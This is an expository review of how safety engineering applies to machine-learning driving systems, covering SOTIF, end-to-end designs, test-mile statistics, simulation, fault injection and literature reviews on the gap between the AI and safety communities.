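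A second standard, ISO 21448, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO published a first version for driver-assistance systems in 2019 and extended it to all levels of automation in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The central concept is the functional insufficiency, a shortfall in what the system can perceive or decide even though nothing in it is broken. The shortfall may be in the specification, as when nobody has specified what the car should do about people hidden behind parked vans, or in performance, as when a camera can't cope with glare. A triggering condition, such as a low sun, then turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. ISO (2022) notes in the introduction that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. It concedes that one could call functional insufficiencies a kind of systematic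 fault, but argues that they need different countermeasures.

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Developers try to discover unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving, then change the system or restrict its use until they are safe. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), written for the US road safety regulator, applies the method to a generic system for motorway driving. It identifies 59 triggering events from technical limitations and 22 from foreseeable misuse, and suggests 126 countermeasures. In one scenario, the lane markings disappear and the system follows the car in front, whose driver is swerving. The suggested countermeasure is to compare that car's path with landmarks beside the road.

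This was a desk analysis with no simulation or testing, so it is better evidence that SOTIF prompts useful questions than that it prevents crashes. The industry experts Becker and colleagues interviewed also thought developers would probably never find all the unknown hazardous scenarios.

Machine-learning teams may prefer SOTIF to ISO 26262 because its repeated search for scenarios resembles their own search for rare cases. But Salay and Czarnecki observed that the version then in draft dealt with the vehicle as a whole and had no equivalent of ISO 26262's detailed requirements for software development. Later guidance, including ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) and the University of York's AMLAS method, is meant to provide one.

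### What end-to-end driving removes

A requirement has to apply to something engineers can observe. The 20-metre requirement for wheelchair users applies to the list of nearby people that the detector passes to the planning software. A tester can look at the list and time how long the wheelchair user takes to appear on it.

*UniSTPA* distinguishes two kinds of end-to-end design. In a monolithic design, a single model turns sensor data directly into driving commands, so there may be no intermediate output to inspect. A modular end-to-end design trains its modules jointly but keeps explicit interfaces between them.

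Salay and colleagues concluded in 2017 that in a monolithic machine-learning system, the software unit, in the usual sense, "no longer exists". Researchers might find a region of the network that seems to detect pedestrians, but that structure could change arbitrarily in the next round of training. They recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components. Leading developers have since moved towards end-to-end designs anyway. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists having fewer components as an advantage of these designs, but lack of interpretability as a significant challenge.

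One response is to restore some of the interfaces. Waymo's jointly trained model does this by representing objects and road features explicitly. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a broadly similar compromise that combines end-to-end training with interpretable interfaces between modules. A tester could then measure again when the wheelchair user appears on the object list.

But passing that test would prove less than it did in the old pipeline. If the planning module also receives other signals from perception, a correct list doesn't guarantee that the planner will act on it. Joint training changes both modules, so approval of the old detector provides little evidence about the new one. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* itself predicts that current methods of assuring a system module by module will reach their limits in fully autonomous cars.

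Developers can also use redundancy. ISO 26262 lets them split a demanding safety requirement between independent parts that each meet a lower integrity level. For instance, two suitable ASIL A parts can together satisfy an ASIL B requirement. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes earlier work on checking the independence and diversity of such parts while the system is running. A runtime monitor could take on part of the safety requirement for an end-to-end model, but this split isn't justified if the monitor and the model fail in the same situations.

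A third approach relies less on the software's internal structure. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, divides the safety argument first by phase of development: writing requirements, checking that the car meets them, and monitoring it after release. The framework includes a case study of an end-to-end car, which may not have a separate pedestrian detector. Organising the argument by phase avoids the need for a separate argument about that component, but relies more on tests of the whole car. Of these designs, only Waymo's is used in a large driverless service, and the others are academic proposals.

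### Is the open road to blame?

The safety engineer Philip Koopman sums up the problem in the slogan "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) reply in *What's Really Different with AI?* that machine learning is not the only cause. They argue that public roads are an open environment, where no developer can foresee every situation a car will meet, whatever kind of software it runs.

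In their example, much like the parked van case, the analysis traces the danger to a specification that didn't mention hidden areas where people might be standing. A hand-written planner built to the same specification would make the same mistake. Machine learning becomes relevant only at the next step, when the team requires the training data to contain labelled hidden areas.

Nolte and colleagues accept that some problems are specific to AI, including uninterpretable models, outputs that change with slight variations in the input, and the difficulty of showing that a dataset is good enough. Kuwajima and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2019, writing that the open environment was not directly a machine-learning problem.

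Nolte and colleagues seem right about the top of the V. A programmer writing a pedestrian detector by hand wouldn't have a complete definition of a pedestrian either. Their argument is weaker lower down the V. Engineers could read the hand-written detector's code, use coverage to help assess their tests, and usually correct one function without affecting the others. The two sources of difficulty are also hard to separate in practice, because developers use machine learning largely for tasks they can't specify.

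The paper supports its position with a hypothetical case, so it can't establish how much of the difficulty comes from each source. Its argument still gives machine-learning teams little excuse to put off safety engineering. If the road causes much of the difficulty, a team can analyse the hazards of passing a parked van today, without waiting for interpretable neural networks. Nolte and colleagues call traditional engineering rigour "a necessary condition for building safe AI-based systems".

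### Safety without a driver

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the definitions in safety standards assume a human driver who deals with whatever the engineers left out. For example, the controllability rating in ISO 26262 depends on what a driver could do to prevent an injury, but a driverless car has no driver.

A human driver notices when conditions have become too difficult. Without one, the car has to recognise that it has left its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to handle. Learned components are poorly suited to this because they may not register a feature that was missing from their training. Koopman and Widen warn that if the training images contain too few people in yellow clothing, the car might not recognise a construction worker directing traffic as a construction worker, or even as a person.

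Another problem is that ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people and deals with harm caused by malfunctions. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents had injured someone. A robotaxi that stops in its lane because its software can't determine how to proceed may avoid a crash but block a fire engine.

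Koopman and Widen also object to judging safety by total risk alone. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths overall but doubles pedestrian deaths. They would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, which could include limits on total risk and on who bears it, and compliance with traffic law. One constraint might be that the car must leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the software's estimate of how likely a collision is. They consider such rules more practical than expecting a car's designers to analyse every way it could disrupt a city.

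The proposed definitions cover a very broad range of safety problems. One is robotaxis attracting passengers away from public transport, which is safer than driving, and a vehicle engineer can do little about that. The definitions are meant as the start of a discussion, and some existing standards already partly match them. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, counts property damage as a loss and considers the vehicle's overall risk.

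The criticism also applies more to the automotive standards than to safety engineering as a whole. Leveson's STPA already uses safety constraints and defines loss broadly, so a team could list "the car delays a fire engine" as a loss from the start.

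## How far can test driving forecast future failures?

Engineers who can't fully specify a learned component or read its logic can still drive the finished car and count its failures. This method, called quantitative fault forecasting, is hard because the worst failures are very rare, even among human drivers.

### The limit after a clean record

Suppose a self-driving car has the same small probability p of killing somebody in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually ask which p would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

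(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95 percent upper limit on its death rate is about 3/n. The latest full-year figure for US roads is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. To bring the limit down to that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death. If one person died, the limit would be about 4.7/n, and the fleet would need about 430 million miles.

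The 95 percent means that a car more dangerous than the limit would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. It is not the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would fail the test 95 percent of the time, and a car ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time.

### How many miles would show an improvement?

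In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

They also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safer than human drivers. If h is the human rate and r is the car's true rate, the distance is:

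n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. Showing that a car is 20 percent safer takes about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Showing that it is 5 percent safer takes 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates.

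| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Some fleets are now much larger than the one Kalra and Paddock imagined, and Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to compare injury and crash rates with those of human drivers, though not death rates. But a developer can't collect driverless miles before its first driverless trip, when it most needs the forecast.

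Official mileage requirements are far smaller. Under rules announced in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), developers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply for commercial deployment. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only rates above 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human rate of reported crashes. California also requires a safety case.

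### Older results from aircraft software

Two papers from 1993 had already described this problem for software in general. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

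Cars are an easier case. At 25 mph, the US death rate is about one death per 3.6 million hours of driving, so matching human drivers is nearly 3,000 times less demanding than the aircraft target. Showing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is much closer to the aircraft problem.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also asked whether engineers could save time by using reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a falling failure rate. In one experiment, the program's failure probability per input was 98 percent after testers removed the first fault and below 0.1 percent after they removed the sixth. If this trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

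*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that testing has diminishing returns because it tends to find the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

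They give a simple rule for an observer who has no prior opinion of a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

By one statistical rule, a system that has run for a given time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. So 273 million miles without a death would give only even odds of another 273 million without one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who wants much more confidence than this must have strong reasons to trust the system before testing begins.

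### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Bayesian inference is the usual way to combine such reasons with test results. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the evidence. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a single limited belief and calculate with the least favourable prior that is compatible with it. In their example, the assessor is 90 percent confident before road testing that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10 percent of the probability sits at a rate just above the human one, where road testing takes longest to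 expose the problem. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are:

odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × e^((h − g)n)

The human death rate is h, and g is the goal, one hundredth of h. Reaching 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence needs 476 million miles.

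The assessor needs evidence to justify the 90 percent starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a safety subsystem that doesn't depend on machine learning and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Safety engineering can produce this kind of evidence, but a recall score alone gives little reason to believe in a hundredfold improvement. Even with a good runtime monitor, 90 percent is a bold starting belief, and Zhao and colleagues say more research is needed on how to support beliefs this strong. Once people have died, the method also requires far more driving than RAND's. After 43 deaths, the same assessor would need 79 billion miles to show that the car was 20 percent safer than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion by RAND's method.

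Forecasts also depend on how detailed the driving records are. A runtime monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by letting the car continue into danger, but a log that records the failure may not record which of these happened. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

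### Does a new release reset the count?

The software in a test fleet keeps changing while the fleet accumulates miles. Retraining can alter a learned component's behaviour in any situation, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. In their view, the only way to be confident that a fix has introduced no new fault is to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. For some large programs with a long history of fixes, the next fix was as likely to make things worse as better. On a strict view, the count of failure-free miles must restart with every release.

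That seems wasteful when most of the car hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence can carry over, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
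| 80% | 170 million |

Oddly, the last figure is more than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch. The calculation for the old version assumed a 90 percent chance that it was a hundred times safer than human drivers. The one for the new version made no such assumption and relied entirely on the comparison with its predecessor.

The case for carrying evidence over therefore depends on the developer justifying something like 99 percent. Rerunning old tests helps, as does keeping the same independently verified monitor. But old tests mostly cover known situations, and a retrained network could get worse in an untested one. Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer deploys in stages, limiting the risk at first while evidence accumulates. The same calculation applies to moving an unchanged car to a new city.

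### Disengagements and near misses

Because deaths are so rare, some researchers instead count disengagements, which are switches from automated driving to the human test driver. California required test companies to report every disengagement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and concluded that the models could help companies plan their tests.

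A 2020 paper argues against using disengagement counts to judge safety. A nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped, which adds a disengagement even though there was no danger. The car and the driver may both overlook a hazard and get through by luck, which adds nothing to the count. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less closely, so the count can fall partly because they are catching fewer mistakes. Publishing the counts also gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements instead of danger.

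Extrapolating the trend can also mislead because disengagements can fall for years even though some updates make the car worse. The relevant forecast is for the newest version, and a bad update doesn't affect the model's predictions until failures start to appear.

California dropped the reports in 2026 because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must now report cases where a test driver takes over after a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This removes many routine takeovers from the data. Depending on how companies read "malfunction", it might also leave out functional insufficiencies, where nothing in the car is broken.

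The new rules also require data on hard braking, a common sign of a near miss. Near misses help engineers find faults before they kill somebody, and Zhao and colleagues recommend studying them for this reason. Forecasting deaths from near misses is harder, because it requires a stable ratio between the two, and a new software release may change that ratio. A car that never detects a pedestrian won't brake hard for one, so hard braking could become less frequent either because the car anticipates hazards better or because it fails to detect more of them.

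### Simulated miles

Developers can test over far more miles in simulation. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles were as good evidence as real ones, Waymo's total would almost be enough for the hardest RAND test in the table.

Developers can also make rare events happen more often in the simulator and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. For example, they might assume that a wheelchair user comes out from behind a van once in a million real trips, but simulate this in one of every ten trips. Each resulting crash then counts as only 1/100,000 of a crash in the estimate. But if it really happens once in 100,000 trips, the estimated crash rate for this hazard is ten times too low.

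The simulator also has to reproduce what the sensors would pick up on a wet night and how people would react to the car. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods usually need validated simulation models. They also describe *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which calls for firmer grounds for judging when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how faithful a simulation is. Validating a simulator for rare events requires real data on those events, which developers lack. Simulation is probably better for comparing two versions of the software in known situations than for estimating how many people a fleet will kill.

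Similar doubts arise when engineers use simulation to interpret road tests. If a monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other drivers would have responded, and the result depends on their model.

### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt part of a system and observe what happens. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu this way in simulation. They defined the safety margin as the distance the car could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needed to stop. They considered a fault critical if it was likely to reduce a positive margin to zero or less.

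Researchers listed 98,400 possible faults, each of which set an output of the driving software to its minimum or maximum value. Trying them all would have taken 615 days, so they built a statistical model of how errors spread through the software and combined it with the physics of the car's motion. The model identified 561 faults as critical in under four hours, and 460 of them proved hazardous. Those occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

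In one motorway example, another car changed lanes and cut the safety margin from 20 metres to 2. The researchers then introduced a fault that raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. The same fault would have done little harm at most other moments, because driving software recalculates its commands many times a second and smooths them, so a brief error often disappears before it affects the car.

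By contrast, 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks produced no hazards. This comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because the random faults were probably milder on average. If they had come from the same list, about 23 of them should have been hazardous. The study still shows how a long series of harmless random tests can miss dangerous combinations of fault and situation.

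Fault injection estimates what happens if a fault occurs, but forecasting failures also requires knowing how often the fault will occur. Hardware engineers may have failure rates for a processor, but nobody has a comparable figure for blind spots in a pedestrian detector. The consequences also depend on the type of fault. *FaultGene* (2026) injected bit flips, in which a single binary digit changes, and found that those in the control software did more damage than those in perception. A blind spot left by training can be worse than a bit flip because the detector may miss the same person in frame after frame.

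### Events the fleet hasn't met yet

The 3/n limit applies to future driving only if that driving resembles the test driving. The formula counts a mile on an empty motorway the same as a mile past a school at closing time. A developer could halve its limit by doubling its total miles with motorway driving alone, and learn almost nothing about how the car drives near schools. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

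Even on the right roads, rare events can add up to a large risk. Suppose there are 500 kinds of situation that the car can't handle, and each occurs once in 50 million miles on average. In 10 million test miles, the fleet would meet about 90 of these kinds. If engineers fixed all 90 perfectly, the car would still meet one of the other 410 about every 120,000 miles. Another 10 million test miles would reveal only about 74 more.

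Hazard analysis might shorten this list where more miles of familiar driving would not, since engineers can think of a wheelchair user behind a van before a test car encounters one. Developers can also send test cars to places and weather they haven't tried, and record how often the cars encounter something that isn't on any list. If a fleet still encounters a new kind of problem every 120,000 miles, its developer should expect another in roughly the next 120,000, even if its cars have hurt few people so far.

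## Does the research literature show a gap?

A group at the University of São Paulo has argued most directly that a gap exists. *Concerns on the Differences Between AI and System Safety Mindsets* (Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues, 2018) reported an "important misalignment" between AI researchers and safety researchers over how AI affects the risks of self-driving cars. It took its definition of a mindset from Leveson, as a set of assumptions, methods or notations so well established that people have a strong incentive to keep using it. It was a viewpoint paper for a computer safety conference, and its evidence came from a preliminary, exploratory reading of the literature.

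The group followed it with a systematic review, in which researchers state their search terms and selection rules so that others can repeat the work.

### From 4,870 records to 59 papers

In *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues searched seven databases for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained one of three terms for AI, one of seven terms for a self-driving car, and the word "safety".

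The search returned 4,870 records, but 3,999 came from SpringerLink, which could not limit a search to those three fields. Checking the fields with a spreadsheet macro left 230 records, and removing duplicates left 97. The researchers then dropped 11 book chapters, editorials and similar items, read the abstracts of the other 86, and rejected 27 as unrelated. The remaining 59 papers date from 1987 to April 2018, and 51 appeared in 2012 or later.

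The researchers sorted the papers by whether they presented AI as lowering or raising the safety risk. They put 48 papers (81 percent) in the first group and 11 (19 percent) in the second. They then grouped the papers by topic, and moved a few between topics before the journal version came out in November 2019:

| Effect of AI on risk | Main topic | Papers (preprint) | Papers (journal) |
|---|---|---|---|
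| Lowers it | Sensors and perception | 21 | 22 |
| Lowers it | Navigation and control | 13 | 11 |
| Lowers it | Fault prevention | 6 | 6 |
| Lowers it | Human factors | 4 | 5 |
| Lowers it | Conceptual models | 4 | 4 |
| Raises it | Fault forecasting | 5 | 5 |
| Raises it | Ethics and policy | 4 | 4 |
| Raises it | Dependability and trust | 2 | 2 |

The perception papers covered tasks such as detecting pedestrians, traffic lights and speed bumps. The fault prevention papers mostly used AI to handle problems elsewhere in the car, such as broken sensors or cyber-attacks, rather than faults in the AI itself. The review uses "fault forecasting" loosely, for testing and validation in general. One of the five papers in that row used traffic simulation to estimate how growing numbers of automated cars would affect road safety and traffic flow.

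Of the 59 papers, 40 dealt with a single part of the car, such as its perception or its control, and 19 dealt with the whole system. All 11 papers that presented AI as a risk were among those 19. Nascimento and colleagues concluded that researchers were not looking critically at how AI in an individual component could make a car less safe.

Their main conclusion was that research on AI in self-driving cars was "not heavily influenced by the safety engineering culture yet". They acknowledged that many of the techniques had impressive results, but doubted whether the error rates were low enough for real cars. They also pointed out that the hazard analysis needed to judge this was missing.

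### Do the counts support the conclusion?

The review's biggest weakness is that it has no comparison field, so readers can't tell whether 19 percent is low. An engineer who publishes a design for a better aircraft radar doesn't usually include a hazard analysis of the aircraft, because the manufacturer does that later. A review of papers that mention both "radar" and "safety" might also find four optimistic papers for every worried one, even though aviation has a strong safety culture.

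The coding by attitude is also crude. There were only two codes, so a paper that described AI as both a benefit and a danger had to go in one group or the other. A paper on detecting speed bumps naturally presents its detector as an improvement, but this reveals little about whether its authors would want a hazard analysis before a car used it. The researchers settled the codes by agreement and don't report how often they initially disagreed. With so few papers, moving six from one group to the other would raise the 19 percent to 29 percent.

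The 11 papers are also a small and mixed group. Philip Koopman wrote or co-wrote two of the five on fault forecasting, one of them only the abstract of a keynote talk. Another of the 11 came from machine-learning researchers, who proposed that each part of the driving software pass on its uncertainty, so the two attitudes don't divide exactly by profession.

The search could also miss papers that use only "neural network" or "deep learning", because its list of AI terms includes "machine learning" but neither of those. Adding "functional safety" would have found no more papers, because the phrase already contains "safety", but adding "dependability" or "hazard" might have. The sample doesn't include the 2017 analysis of ISO 26262 by Salay and colleagues, perhaps because its title refers to "automotive software" and not to an autonomous vehicle.

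It is hard to tell which way these omissions bias the result. More safety terms would probably add to the 11 papers, while "neural network" would probably add many perception papers to the 48. The search also excluded every paper that didn't mention safety, including detector papers that might have been the best evidence for a gap.

The conclusion about culture goes further than the data. Nascimento and colleagues write that the studies seem to come more from computing fields "with no tradition regarding safety culture", and they cite their own 2018 viewpoint paper for this claim. They recorded each paper's attitude, topic, techniques, problem, findings and suggestions for future work, but not its authors' professions.

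Six of the ten researchers belonged to the university's Safety Analysis Group, and one of them had more than 15 years' experience as an independent safety assessor on railway, air traffic and defence projects. People with this background may be too quick to conclude that a hazard analysis is missing, but they are well qualified to judge. The other four worked for Ericsson, which funded the research, and three of them specialised in AI. The review was therefore not the work of safety engineers alone, though it would be more convincing if a second team coded the same papers.

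Published papers are poor evidence of what companies do. Developers have little reason to publish their hazard analyses, so a literature search would miss them even if every company had done one.

The split between components and whole systems is more reliable than the 81 and 19 percent figures. None of the 40 component papers presented AI as a risk, and a few coding errors wouldn't change that result much. The split also matches the missing link between perception and the whole car that Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues described in 2021. Still, a researcher trying to improve a detector has little reason to present it as a risk, so some of this pattern would exist in any field.

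### Safety research after 2018

Much has changed since the search ended in April 2018. Three of the São Paulo researchers worked on a larger review, *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* (Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues, 2022). It covers every industry and uses far more search terms, including "neural network", "hazard analysis" and "safety case". The researchers found 5,090 papers published up to August 2022 and considered 978 of them relevant.

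Of these, 329 were about assuring the safety of AI that performs a safety-critical function, and 487 used AI for such a function but showed no evidence of a safety assessment. A paper could belong to both categories. Up to 2015, no more than four papers a year dealt with assurance. In 2021 there were 84, compared with 97 that showed no evidence of an assessment.

The imbalance appears to have shrunk, but the two reviews are hard to compare. The 2022 search accepted only papers with a phrase such as "risk assessment" or "safety analysis" in the title, abstract or keywords, which favoured research on assurance. Even so, the 487 papers without an assessment outnumbered the 329 on assurance. But the researchers sorted the papers without reading the full text, so they may have missed assessments described in some of the 487. When they did read the 329 assurance papers in full, they gave 115 of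 them a low score for quality and relevance.

The 2019 review also listed several kinds of research as missing, including fault injection, FMEA for AI, better software testing, explainable AI, and "safety envelopes", which are limits the car must stay within regardless of what its learned software outputs. Researchers were working on several of these gaps within about four years. Jha and colleagues published fault-injection experiments on driving software in 2019, and by 2022 Silva Neto and colleagues counted testing, safety envelopes and explainable AI among the main approaches to assuring AI.

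Some of the newer research belongs to fields that barely existed in 2018. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* started with 1,014 search results on hazards that arise without a malfunction, and kept 51 papers from 2018 to 2023. The earlier review could hardly have found these papers, because ISO published its first document on the subject in 2019. But the newer review deliberately included only safety papers, so its total doesn't measure safety's share of all research on self-driving cars.

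Other researchers have built safety arguments for particular learned components. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists such work on pedestrian detection at crossings, an emergency braking system, and the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts how other road users will move. Nascimento and colleagues had not found this kind of component-level safety research.

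A newer problem comes from vision-language-action (VLA) models, which produce driving actions from camera images and instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell the car to hurry, or to pull over somewhere unsafe. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* also reports that existing methods of building safety cases by hand do not address hazards that arise from such instructions. Safety researchers seem to be analysing each new kind of driving software after machine-learning researchers have built it, although hazard analysis should begin much earlier.

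Despite the growth in publications, engineers from several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), reported no generally effective way to argue that a learned driving system is safe.

### How machine-learning papers treat safety in 2026

A growing safety literature would do little to close the gap if machine-learning researchers ignored it. The surveys they write give some idea of whether they do.

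*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from August 2026, began with 432 records and kept 114. Its core search terms were names of methods and benchmarks, such as "world model autonomous driving" and "NAVSIM", and included no terms from safety engineering, though its selection rules allowed critiques of safety. The survey compares 20 driving methods and benchmarks and lists the evidence for each. That evidence consists of benchmark results, simulated routes, company tests and one demonstration on real roads, and includes no hazard analysis or safety case.

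This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The list was meant to compare how researchers evaluate driving performance, and the survey left out proprietary systems that lacked enough technical detail. A company could have done a thorough hazard analysis for a car the survey excluded.

The survey also criticizes how the field tests its systems. A common test, called open-loop evaluation, measures how far a planned path is from the one a human driver took in a recording. The car never drives the planned path, so the test can't show whether it would recover from a mistake. The survey concludes that these distances alone are limited evidence of safe driving. It also describes Fail2Drive, a benchmark on which strong models did much worse when researchers changed the conditions. The overall driving score had hidden this weakness. Safety engineers similarly complain that averages can hide weaknesses.

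Some machine-learning researchers now work on safety directly. *DriveSafer* (2026) adds penalties for unsafe behaviour to the training objective, and its software rejects physically infeasible paths while the car is driving. The paper criticises older benchmarks on which "blind" models, which plan without information about the road scene, got top scores, and it favours newer metrics that track driving safety more closely.

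In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this is mostly fault removal and fault tolerance. Both are useful, but the project takes its examples of failure largely from benchmarks and datasets of rare events, so it could miss hazards that don't appear in them.

### One field or two?

Some researchers think the two traditions are already close. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of AI safety research in general, mapped which keywords appear together in papers and found four clusters, including one on safe reinforcement learning and one on the robustness and accuracy of models that learn from labelled examples. The review compares these with the traditional aims of preventing failures and making systems behave predictably, and calls AI safety research "a natural extension of traditional technological safety practices".

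This is partly right, since a detector that works in fog as well as sunshine makes a car more dependable. But the review likens the robustness work to reliability engineering, and Leveson's main argument is that reliable parts do not make a safe system. Researchers can also pursue the same aim with different methods. Keyword maps show which subjects appear together, but not whether anyone began by working out how the whole car could injure someone.

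Safety researchers still see a division. Nolte and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they hoped to help "close the gap between system-level and AI-specific safety analyses".

No review from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the 2019 coding, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 19 percent to see whether the imbalance persists. Research on assuring learned driving software is no longer scarce, so the original complaint is out of date on that point. The search terms and evaluation methods of a few recent papers suggest that the two communities still work separately, but this evidence is not conclusive.

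Researchers could measure the separation more directly by looking at who writes papers with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) did this for AI safety and AI ethics. It used co-authorship instead of citations because writing a paper together shows real engagement with a colleague's research, while people cite papers for many reasons.

A similar study of self-driving research could classify authors by where they usually publish, and then count the partnerships that cross between the two groups. If a share s of the authors were safety engineers, and people chose co-authors at random, the expected share of mixed partnerships would be about:

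2 × s × (1 − s)

As a hypothetical example, if 20 percent of authors were safety engineers and co-authors paired at random, about 32 percent of partnerships would be mixed. An observed share of 5 percent would point to two separate communities, and a rise over several years would suggest they were coming together. The same calculation for aircraft or railway software would provide the comparison the 2019 review lacked.

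*Mind the Gap!* excluded everyone who had contributed to only one paper, which left 4,564 authors, or 22 percent of the total. In self-driving research, the same rule could remove many company engineers, who may publish once and then return to unpublished work.

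## What keeps machine-learning teams and safety engineers apart?

Published papers say little about how companies work day to day, so explanations for the gap rely on the history of the field, public statements by company leaders, and a handful of interviews and surveys. Some of this evidence is about self-driving cars, but the rest is about AI teams in general, many of which build products that could not cause a traffic accident.

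### From desert races to a "solvable problem"

Many self-driving groups trace their origins to robot driving contests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, first held in 2004. Stilgoe's *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* describes how the contests shaped the field. In the first, held in the Mojave Desert, the best car covered 7 miles of a 150-mile course. Five vehicles finished the following year, and six finished an urban version in 2007. The later events drew attention to engineers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, who later joined some of the leading company teams.

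DARPA's contests rewarded teams whose cars reached the finish, and a team whose car failed in the desert lost little more than the race. They also encouraged developers to put all the intelligence into the car, because military vehicles have to cope with unstructured environments. From the 1950s until the end of the century, most people planning automated cars had assumed that the highways would need to be intelligent too. Stilgoe, who works in science and technology studies at University College London, suggests that DARPA may have sent civilian developers in an unhelpful direction.

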